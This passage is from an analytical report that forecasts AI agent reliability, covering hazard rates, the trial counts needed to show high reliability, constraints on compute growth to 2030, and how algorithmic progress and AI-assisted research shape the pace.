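The two measures conflict partly because the hazard rate covers only runs without a fatal mistake so far, whereas Mittal's accuracy per step includes steps that come after a mistake. An agent that gets one balance wrong may get every later balance wrong too. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of a new mistake at each of 30 steps and never recovers. Its average accuracy falls from 76% over the first ten steps to 27% over the last ten, although the hazard rate stays at 5%.

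The hidden-network task gives better evidence of a rising hazard, because it counts only whether the whole run succeeds. DeepSeek-V3 completed 67% of eight-step chains. With a constant hazard, it should have completed about 45% of 16-step chains, but it completed 27%. The success rates of two other large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, fell even more sharply. The samples look small, since every success rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth.

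The choice of tasks may explain the remaining difference. Mittal varied the number of steps within one type of task, while METR compared different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, suggests that human time may measure a task's difficulty rather than the number of chances to fail. The gap between ability and difficulty would then determine the odds of success, as in Nguyen and Fithian's model. Success would fall with task length even if mistakes never accumulated, and METR's curve could not be used to infer what happens within a run.

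Agents on METR's programming tasks can also often test their work and repair mistakes, whereas Mittal's agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Mittal's models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by 2026 standards. The study's forecasts for longer tasks need particular caution because it projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

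If the hazard rose during a task, long tasks would be much harder than short ones, but the pace of improvement would not necessarily slow, because it compares successive models on the same tasks. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, notes that K stayed near 0.6 as models improved, and that progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task. This supports the assumption that the success curve shifts without changing shape.

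### How many trials a nine requires

None of these tests comes close to measuring 99.9% reliability. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1%, a tester needs enough trials for this chance to fall to 5% when p is exactly 0.1%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Each further nine requires about ten times as many trials.

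| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. Even a system with a true reliability of 99.95% would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Smaller samples give imprecise estimates. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes 45 of 50 trials, and the 95% interval for its true pass rate runs from 79% to 96%.

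Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than showing that it lies below a limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing safety-critical AI, gives a formula for the number of trials needed, which comes to about 15,400 for measuring a failure rate of 0.1% to within half its value. To detect one year's gain of 0.27 nines from 99.9% reliability, a tester would need nearly 30,000 trials of each model and would still miss the gain about half the time.

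Repeating the same tasks can't fully replace testing on new ones, which is why *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between attempts from variation between tasks. A model could pass 100 tasks 30 times each, for 3,000 successes, and still always fail on 2% of other tasks of the same kind. The Princeton team used 26 tasks from τ-bench, and even a perfect score on them would show only about 89% reliability on new tasks of that kind.

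GPT-6 Astra's perfect results on Thinkingbox add up to more than 4,700 successful runs, but the tasks were selected afterwards because the model never failed on them. Showing 99.9% reliability on those tasks would take new trials.

Faulty test items create a separate limit. The Princeton team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. If a share f of items fails every correct answer, then

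measured error = f + (1 − f) × true error

If 1% of a benchmark's items are faulty, a model with a true reliability of 99% appears to have 1.70 nines, and a model at 99.9% appears to have 1.96. The benchmark therefore shows only about a quarter of the one-nine difference between them. Running more trials cannot fix this, because the faulty items create the same error floor every time.

However, faulty items do not explain the flat Princeton scores. Accuracy and predictability were better on the corrected subset of τ-bench than on the full benchmark, but consistency and robustness were not reliably better.

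### Does the projection overstate the pace?

The Princeton study is weak evidence against the projection, because its scores could stay nearly flat while failures on a fixed set of tasks fell quickly. Thinkingbox challenges the projection more directly. Its results fit the slower forecast from Apple's exponents well, but they suggest that the pace from METR's latest trend is too fast for at least some office work. CoworkerBench points the other way. Neither benchmark tests the power law at high reliability, because the best models on each still fail about a third of the time.

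The slower forecast is therefore safer for work outside programming, but the evidence for it comes from results below one nine (90% reliability). Nobody has shown that models gain their second and third nines as fast as the first.

Reliability in real use can also fall short of a projection that is right about the benchmark. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared tasks in a clean environment with the same tasks plus added hazards. The five models that scored best on the clean versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. In nines, that is a drop from 1.15 to 0.27, or about three years of progress at 0.27 nines a year.

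## What could slow compute growth around 2030

The estimate of 0.22 to 0.27 nines a year assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold annually. To sustain that growth, developers need more chips, better chips or longer training runs every year. Electricity supply, chip manufacturing capacity, construction times and funding could each slow this growth between 2027 and the early 2030s.

### What looked feasible for 2030

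Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) gives the best-known estimate. It covers four constraints: power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay in each step of training). For each, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run it would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. They also assumed one company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the available power and chips.

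| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicted that training compute would keep growing 4x to 5x a year and reach about 10^29 FLOP. It described the technical obstacles as surmountable and named investment as the largest uncertainty.

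These figures allow less growth than they seem to. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Getting from there to 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 is a 400-fold increase in five and a half years:

400^(1/5.5) ≈ 3.0

So the 2024 estimate supports growth of about 3x a year. At 5x a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 17 times the estimate and more than power would allow even at the top of its range.

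Developers may also choose to use less compute for a training run than they could. According to Epoch AI estimates reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, a page of data-centre statistics, OpenAI used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 but only about 6 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-5. If no training run has used more compute than Grok 4's by the end of 2026, the compute of the largest run would have to grow 4.5x a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

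### Run length

Training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year, but very long runs are wasteful. A developer who starts a run commits to the algorithms and chips of that day, and a rival who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that better algorithms and chips together make each dollar of computing r times as productive every year. For a run that must end on a given date, the value of starting L years earlier is proportional to

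L × r^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1/ln(r). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, so r is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit on training run length. If algorithms improve 6x a year, as the more recent estimate suggests, the best length is 5.7 months. Run length may even have stopped growing already, since Epoch AI noted in 2025 that frontier runs reportedly lasted about two months.

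If training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. They may also be able to add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the argument for keeping runs short.

### Power

The power needed for a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run in 2030 depends heavily on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but chips would be four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. If the run still lasted 72 days, it would need 17 GW. A later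 analysis by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW.

No single site is close to 6 GW yet. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.25 GW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists 2.26 GW for the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, due in 2028. Cooling and other overhead would bring Fairwater to about 2.7 GW, so a 6 GW run would need more than two such sites working together. But Epoch AI includes only projects already under construction, and work has not yet begun on most sites that will open in 2030.

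Total power has grown faster than the 2024 study expected. Its central projection was 30 GW for AI data centres in the United States by 2030, up from about 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023. By late November 2026, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, had 20.4 GW including overhead. One company might use 8 GW of the projected 30 GW for a single training run. It is harder to concentrate enough power in one place, or to connect distant sites well enough to train one model, than to increase total power.

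Newer chips also do more computation with the same electricity. Meta's Hyperion site, due to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, would have 2.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but use only about 1.3 times the electric power. Electricity supply therefore looks more likely to limit compute growth to 2x or 3x a year than to stop it.

### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 14 million H100 equivalents if it lasted nine months and the chips achieved 30% of their peak speed at 8-bit precision. Chip makers can supply that many. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million, an increase of about 13 million. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI.

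Growth of 5x a year looks harder to sustain. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the largest training run grows faster than the chip supply, it uses a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI put that share at about 2.5% in 2025. If training compute grows 5x a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.5x, the share doubles every year. It reaches 40% after four years, which was the 2024 study's upper estimate for one company, and 80% after five. The chip supply would therefore force growth down towards 2.5x by about 2030, but it would still be enough for a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run. If training compute grew 3x a year instead, the share would be only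 about 6% after five years.

### Data and latency

A shortage of data is more likely to reduce the benefit of extra compute than to stop developers from using it. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI warned that training runs could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027. Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which needs several times more text per active parameter than ordinary models do to make the best use of compute.

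*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay by Vladimir Nesov, estimates that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets developers had disclosed contained about 40 trillion. Even a dataset of 100 trillion would have to be repeated 14 times, but experiments on smaller datasets suggest that repeated text is nearly as good as new text only up to about five repetitions.

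Images, video and text generated by AI could fill the gap. Reinforcement learning needs especially little human data. For its R1 model, DeepSeek is estimated to have turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers into trillions of tokens of generated training text. It is still uncertain whether such data is as useful as new human writing across all subjects.

Latency should become a constraint later. Each training step has to pass through the model's layers in order, and larger models need more steps. Developers can process more text in each step, but the returns diminish beyond a certain batch size. The resulting limit of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP is far above the 2 × 10^29 estimate, though growth of 5x a year would reach the bottom of that range by the end of 2030.

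### Lead times

Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see whether the last expansion paid off. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
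| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument depends on investors expanding compute in stages. Paying for a thousandfold expansion at once would be ruinous if they misjudged the returns, so they are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait for results and then decide on the next. Growth slows as each stage takes longer than the last.

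Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. The value of that compute had been growing 2.2x a year, a rate that would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to about 2035, and the value would then grow only about 1.5x a year on average over the decade. With chip performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year, computing power would still grow about 2.3x a year.

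So far, spending has not slowed in this way. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing 3x a year, and companies have shown they can shorten construction schedules, with xAI finishing the first Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI also acknowledges that lead times may grow by only four months per tenfold increase. Investors might not wait for each model's revenue if its benchmark results make them confident enough in its value.

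Chip factory construction is harder to speed up. A new plant begun in early 2027 would take until 2031 or 2032, so chips made in 2030 will have to come from existing plants, plants already under construction, and upgrades started by about 2028. One reader of Nesov's essay expected factory capacity to run short around 2028 even if investors were willing to keep spending.

Data centres take less time, about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI starts counting when it sees land clearing or finds a permit for it, which leaves out much of the earlier work of finding a site and arranging power. Companies will have to choose most of the large sites for 2030 by 2028.

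### Capital

The leading developers have grown faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Smaller AI companies, open models and systems that recommend videos or select advertisements accounted for much of the rest.

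That headroom could disappear within a few years. In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Because other large developers are expanding too, the headroom would run out sooner.

From then on, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Josh You calculates that maintaining 4x growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world economic output. Such spending would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

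Forecasters expect capital spending to grow much more slowly. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. The research firm TrendForce expects more in the near term. In October it forecast that nine cloud companies would spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a rise of 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes some of the increase to more expensive equipment. Computing power will therefore rise less than spending.

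The flat forecast for 2027 to 2030 deserves some scepticism, because analysts' recent predictions have been far too low. Their consensus estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Still, the companies can no longer fund the old rate of growth from their own cash. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from operations grew 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects negative free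 cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies that also includes SpaceX, with a recovery only by 2029.

Companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion in equity. This lets spending exceed AI revenue for some years, but lenders and shareholders expect a return, so revenue then has to catch up.

### If funding stops growing

Nesov's essay estimates how much compute growth would remain if revenue did not catch up. It compares the cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the cluster of 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55x a year. Cheaper computing contributes about 1.4x a year, and most of the rest comes from larger budgets.

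Nesov estimated the cost of the Abilene system at $22–28 billion, with costs rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he did not expect unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as its price improves, which is 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years instead of six.

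The Abilene forecast has held up well. Nesov expected the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1.02 million. His forecast of a system with about 15 million in 2028 now looks too early. Hyperion will have only about a quarter of that in January 2028, and even at the record single-site growth rate of 3.3x a year, no site would reach 15 million until early 2029.

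Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* raised several objections to the 1.4x figure. One calculated growth from chip supply instead of budgets. In that estimate, chip production grows 1.3x a year and each chip's efficiency 1.2x, so compute grows 1.56x. Nesov accepted that investment might keep rising slowly and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045. But he did not expect a smooth path, because a slowdown could bankrupt many AI companies, and investment would then recover from a lower level.

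Another objection was that chip makers' profit margins would shrink in a weaker market, so the same money would buy more computing. Nesov replied that removing these margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. That would add less compute than three years of growth at 1.4x per year, and it can happen only once. Growth could also be slower than 1.4x, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales, and flat spending on AI chips could slow improvements in the chips.

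Compute growth would also slow gradually instead of dropping from 3.55x to 1.4x at once. When purchases have been growing 2.5x a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the total stock. If spending then stays flat and chips improve 1.49x a year, the stock grows 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. Josh You also argues that flat spending can expand the stock of compute for years.

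### The case for growth through 2030

In the November 2026 update of its dashboard, Epoch AI still wrote that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". The best evidence for this is the data centers under construction. The record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI expects the record to rise little beyond Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then return to the trend when a site in Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion open.

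Hyperion could support a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, assuming nine months at 30% of peak speed. If the capacity of the largest single site then kept growing 3.3x a year, it would reach the 14 million H100 equivalents needed for a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run by early 2029, and the run could finish that year. If capacity grew 2.5x a year, the run could finish in the first half of 2030.

The trend of 3.3x a year is less certain than the construction plans. It is based on ten observations, several from the same sites. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5x a year. Extending the 3.3x trend to January 2028 gives about 5 million H100 equivalents, well above Hyperion's planned 3.7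 million. Epoch AI considers growth above the trend unlikely through 2028, so even the optimistic case for single sites falls short of 5x a year.

Money may also be easier to raise than the cash-flow figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors have lent nearly $50 billion for a large expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this buys Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

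Suppliers carry much of the risk. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google provides similar support for the data centres. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Their willingness to lend without the guarantee suggests that finance will not limit growth in the next year or two.

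It is less clear whether this kind of financing can support growth until 2030. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of deployments by 2028. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang estimates that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion, according to The Information, so those deployments could cost $1 trillion, 20 times the debt raised for Anthropic's project. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. Supplier guarantees can lower borrowing costs, but they also expose more companies to the risk that demand for AI disappoints.

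Revenue growth is the strongest argument against a slowdown. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that AI developers' revenue, then growing about 3x a year, could match the investment needed through 2030. Anthropic has since grown much faster, from about $9 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February. If their combined revenue tripled every year from those levels, it would exceed $1 trillion by late 2028, close to Vanguard's figure for that year's capital spending. That would make the current level of investment much easier to justify, but it would not by itself pay for spending that doubles every year. Revenue also has to cover salaries, electricity and other running costs.

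### Three paths after 2030

The limits suggest three plausible growth rates for training compute. The table shows how fast spending would have to rise to reach each rate, assuming that chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year and that training runs stop getting longer and stop taking up a growing share of the world's chips.

| Growth in training compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Increase over five years | Required growth in spending |
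|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 0.70 | 3,125x | 3.4x a year |
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 98x | 1.7x a year |
| 1.4x a year | 0.15 | 5.4x | None |

**Growth stays at 5x.** AI revenue would have to keep multiplying, and chip factories, power plants and data centres would have to expand much faster than they do now. AI could make this possible by automating construction and chip production or by greatly speeding up economic growth. Otherwise, 5x growth past 2030 is very unlikely, because the largest training run would soon need more chips than the world had.

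**Growth falls to 2.5x a year.** This matches recent growth in chip sales, and the sites planned through 2028 support about this rate. Spending would not have to rise 1.7x every year from the start, because the largest runs can still take a larger share of the world's chips. If the world's total stock of chips grew 1.6x a year and the largest run used 5% of it in 2030, 2.5x growth would raise that share to about 47% by 2035.

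**Growth falls to 1.4x.** Investors stop increasing their spending, and the largest run's share of the world's chips stops rising. This could happen soon after 2030 if AI revenue disappoints, or several years later if companies first use up the remaining room for growth. A financial crash could push growth below 1.4x for a time, while continued expansion of chip production could keep it nearer 1.6x.

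## What a compute slowdown does to the pace

Growth in training compute accounts for part of the pace at which reliability improves, and better algorithms account for the rest. If investors stop raising their budgets, the contribution from compute shrinks. Algorithmic progress might not slow, because a better algorithm takes no extra compute to use once somebody has found it. But researchers need chips to test ideas, and if chips are what limits them, algorithmic progress will slow along with compute. If training compute grew 1.4x a year, reliability would improve more than two and a half times as fast if algorithms kept improving at their old rate as it would if their progress slowed in proportion to compute.

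### Why algorithms might slow too

Whitfill and colleagues argue most explicitly that compute growth and algorithmic progress slow together. They measured the horizon elasticity to check a wider, four-step model of how compute produces longer time horizons.

1. A model's time horizon Y depends on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, A:

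   Y = F(A × C)

   At this stage F can be almost any smooth function.

2. Algorithms improve through experiments:

   yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, which goes to research experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe research in general.

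3. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too:

   growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If algorithms improved faster than this, the easy ideas would run out faster than new experiments could make up for the loss, and progress would slow back down.

4. If a company always splits its research and development (R&D) compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and

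   growth of Y = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. In the model, that can happen only if the elasticity is constant, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of time horizons is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. These are logarithmic rates, so halving fivefold annual growth gives about 2.2x a year, the square root of five.

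For OpenAI, the fixed number is about 1, because its R&D compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. A separate estimate of λ/β for OpenAI, 0.95, gives a similar result when combined with the elasticity of 0.454, since 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) is about 0.89.

The same result applies to nines of reliability. Once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of nines on a fixed set of tasks, so the number of nines gained per year is proportional to horizon growth and therefore to compute growth.

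Slower compute growth reduces the pace of algorithmic progress only if β is above zero, meaning that ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed stock of research chips would keep algorithms improving exponentially, and slower compute growth would merely stop the rate of improvement from rising. Horizons grew steadily for years while experimental compute multiplied, which suggests that β is above zero.

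Whitfill and colleagues also leave researchers out of the basic model, partly for simplicity and partly because compute may well be the main bottleneck. That choice rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, do better research as a result, and accelerate progress without more chips.

### The forecast for OpenAI

To make a forecast from the model, the team reconstructed OpenAI's R&D spending from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted the dollars into operations. Through 2030, it used OpenAI's own spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025. After that, it assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows.

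If compute had stayed on its old trend, models would have reached a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029. With the slowdown, they reach it in 2033. At 80% success, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years.

A slowdown delays higher reliability more because it comes later. Both horizons are still short of one month when compute growth slows around 2028, but the 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth to one month happens at the slow rate. With horizons doubling every seven months, growing by a factor of five takes 16 months. At a third of that speed it takes just over four years, so the 80% milestone is delayed almost three years more than the 50% one. That is close to the three-year difference in the forecast, which has delays of four years for 50% and seven for 80%. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth nines, which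 come later than 80%.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative. OpenAI's projections were more than a year old by late 2026, and the forecast starts from the older seven-month doubling time.

### Researchers, diminishing returns and delays

In one variant of the model, algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour (weight 0.67) and experimental compute (weight 0.33), and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small despite labour's large weight because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

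Labour offsets more of the slowdown when compute growth falls further, from 5x to 1.4x. With the same coefficients, the horizon grows at 31% of its old rate, compared with 21% under strict proportionality. This assumes that companies keep hiring at the same rate through a slump in investment. If they cut hiring in line with compute, the figure falls back to 21%.

In a second variant, the team allowed for diminishing returns by refitting its forecast with an elasticity that declines as compute grows. This raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success from two years to seven. When returns diminish, each milestone takes more compute, so more of the required growth happens during the slowdown. The team therefore regards its main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish.

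However, strict proportionality is somewhat too pessimistic for the first few years of a deep slowdown. Algorithmic progress does not drop as soon as compute growth does, because earlier growth in experiments has not yet had its full effect. The team ignores this delay because half of the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing fast. But the adjustment time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of compute. If λ is 1, half of the adjustment takes about five months when compute grows 5x a year and about two years when it grows 1.4x a year.

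A developer could also gain reliability by shifting compute from experiments to training. The team's variant with diminishing returns assumes that training takes a tenth of R&D compute. Raising that share to half would multiply training compute by five and cut experimental compute by 44%. If the error exponent is 0.27 and algorithmic progress responds to that cut as in the model, the developer would get a one-time net gain of about 0.14 nines.

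### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The main evidence against proportionality is that horizon growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 while compute growth did not. METR's latest estimate is that horizons grow tenfold a year. If the fixed number for OpenAI is about 1, its R&D compute would have to grow tenfold a year too, but its total compute grew only about 4x a year up to the end of 2025.

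*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) extrapolates from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days. It projects that models will reach one-month tasks 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. The same calculation gives mid-2028 for tasks that take a working week, but models had reached those by November 2026, about a year and a half ahead of the trend.

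Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizons. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models predicted later results best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

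A defender of the proportional model can reply that large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) was a single discovery. In the model, a sudden improvement in A lengthens the horizon but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would end up about nine times as long as on the old trend, a gain of almost two years of ordinary progress. At K = 0.6, this adds about 0.6 nines, after which reliability improves at the old pace.

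Reasoning models also use far more compute when they answer, which the proportional model leaves out. Part of the speed-up may therefore have come from this extra compute.

The slope that Epoch AI found is evidence against the reply. After a one-off jump, progress should return to its old rate, but reasoning models kept improving faster. The faster rate may be temporary, because developers were still increasing RL from a small base. But more than two years after the first reasoning models, growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed.

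### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could more permanently break the link between compute and algorithmic progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and they now have.

METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026, in the assessment that found progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

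The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4x. METR also warned that Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks, and that the company's comparatively slow earlier progress makes any acceleration look larger.

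The effect of a compute slowdown depends more on what caused the recent acceleration than on how large the acceleration was. METR judged that faster growth in the scale of training did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for this split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out any major, high-impact training task independently.

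METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out.

If AI did double the overall rate of progress, algorithmic progress must have much more than doubled. At the older rates, effective compute grows 17.5x a year. Doubling that rate on a log scale gives 306x a year, so if training compute still grows 5x, algorithms have to improve 61x. If algorithms kept improving that fast after compute growth fell to 1.4x, reliability would improve by 0.53 nines a year at an exponent of 0.27, faster than the 0.34 at the older rates without a slowdown.

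The rival explanation is that RL caused Anthropic's acceleration, as it did OpenAI's in 2024. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist also notes that two successive speed-ups would imply that the industry's frontier is moving four times as fast as before, which it is not.

This fits the public record well. But METR had access to unreleased models and to Anthropic's internal data on RL and pretraining, and still thought AI was the main cause. Mowshowitz says that adding the internal models raised the measured acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x, and argues that a single step up at one model no longer fits the data. The dispute will be hard to settle while most of the evidence is redacted.

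### Experiments still need chips

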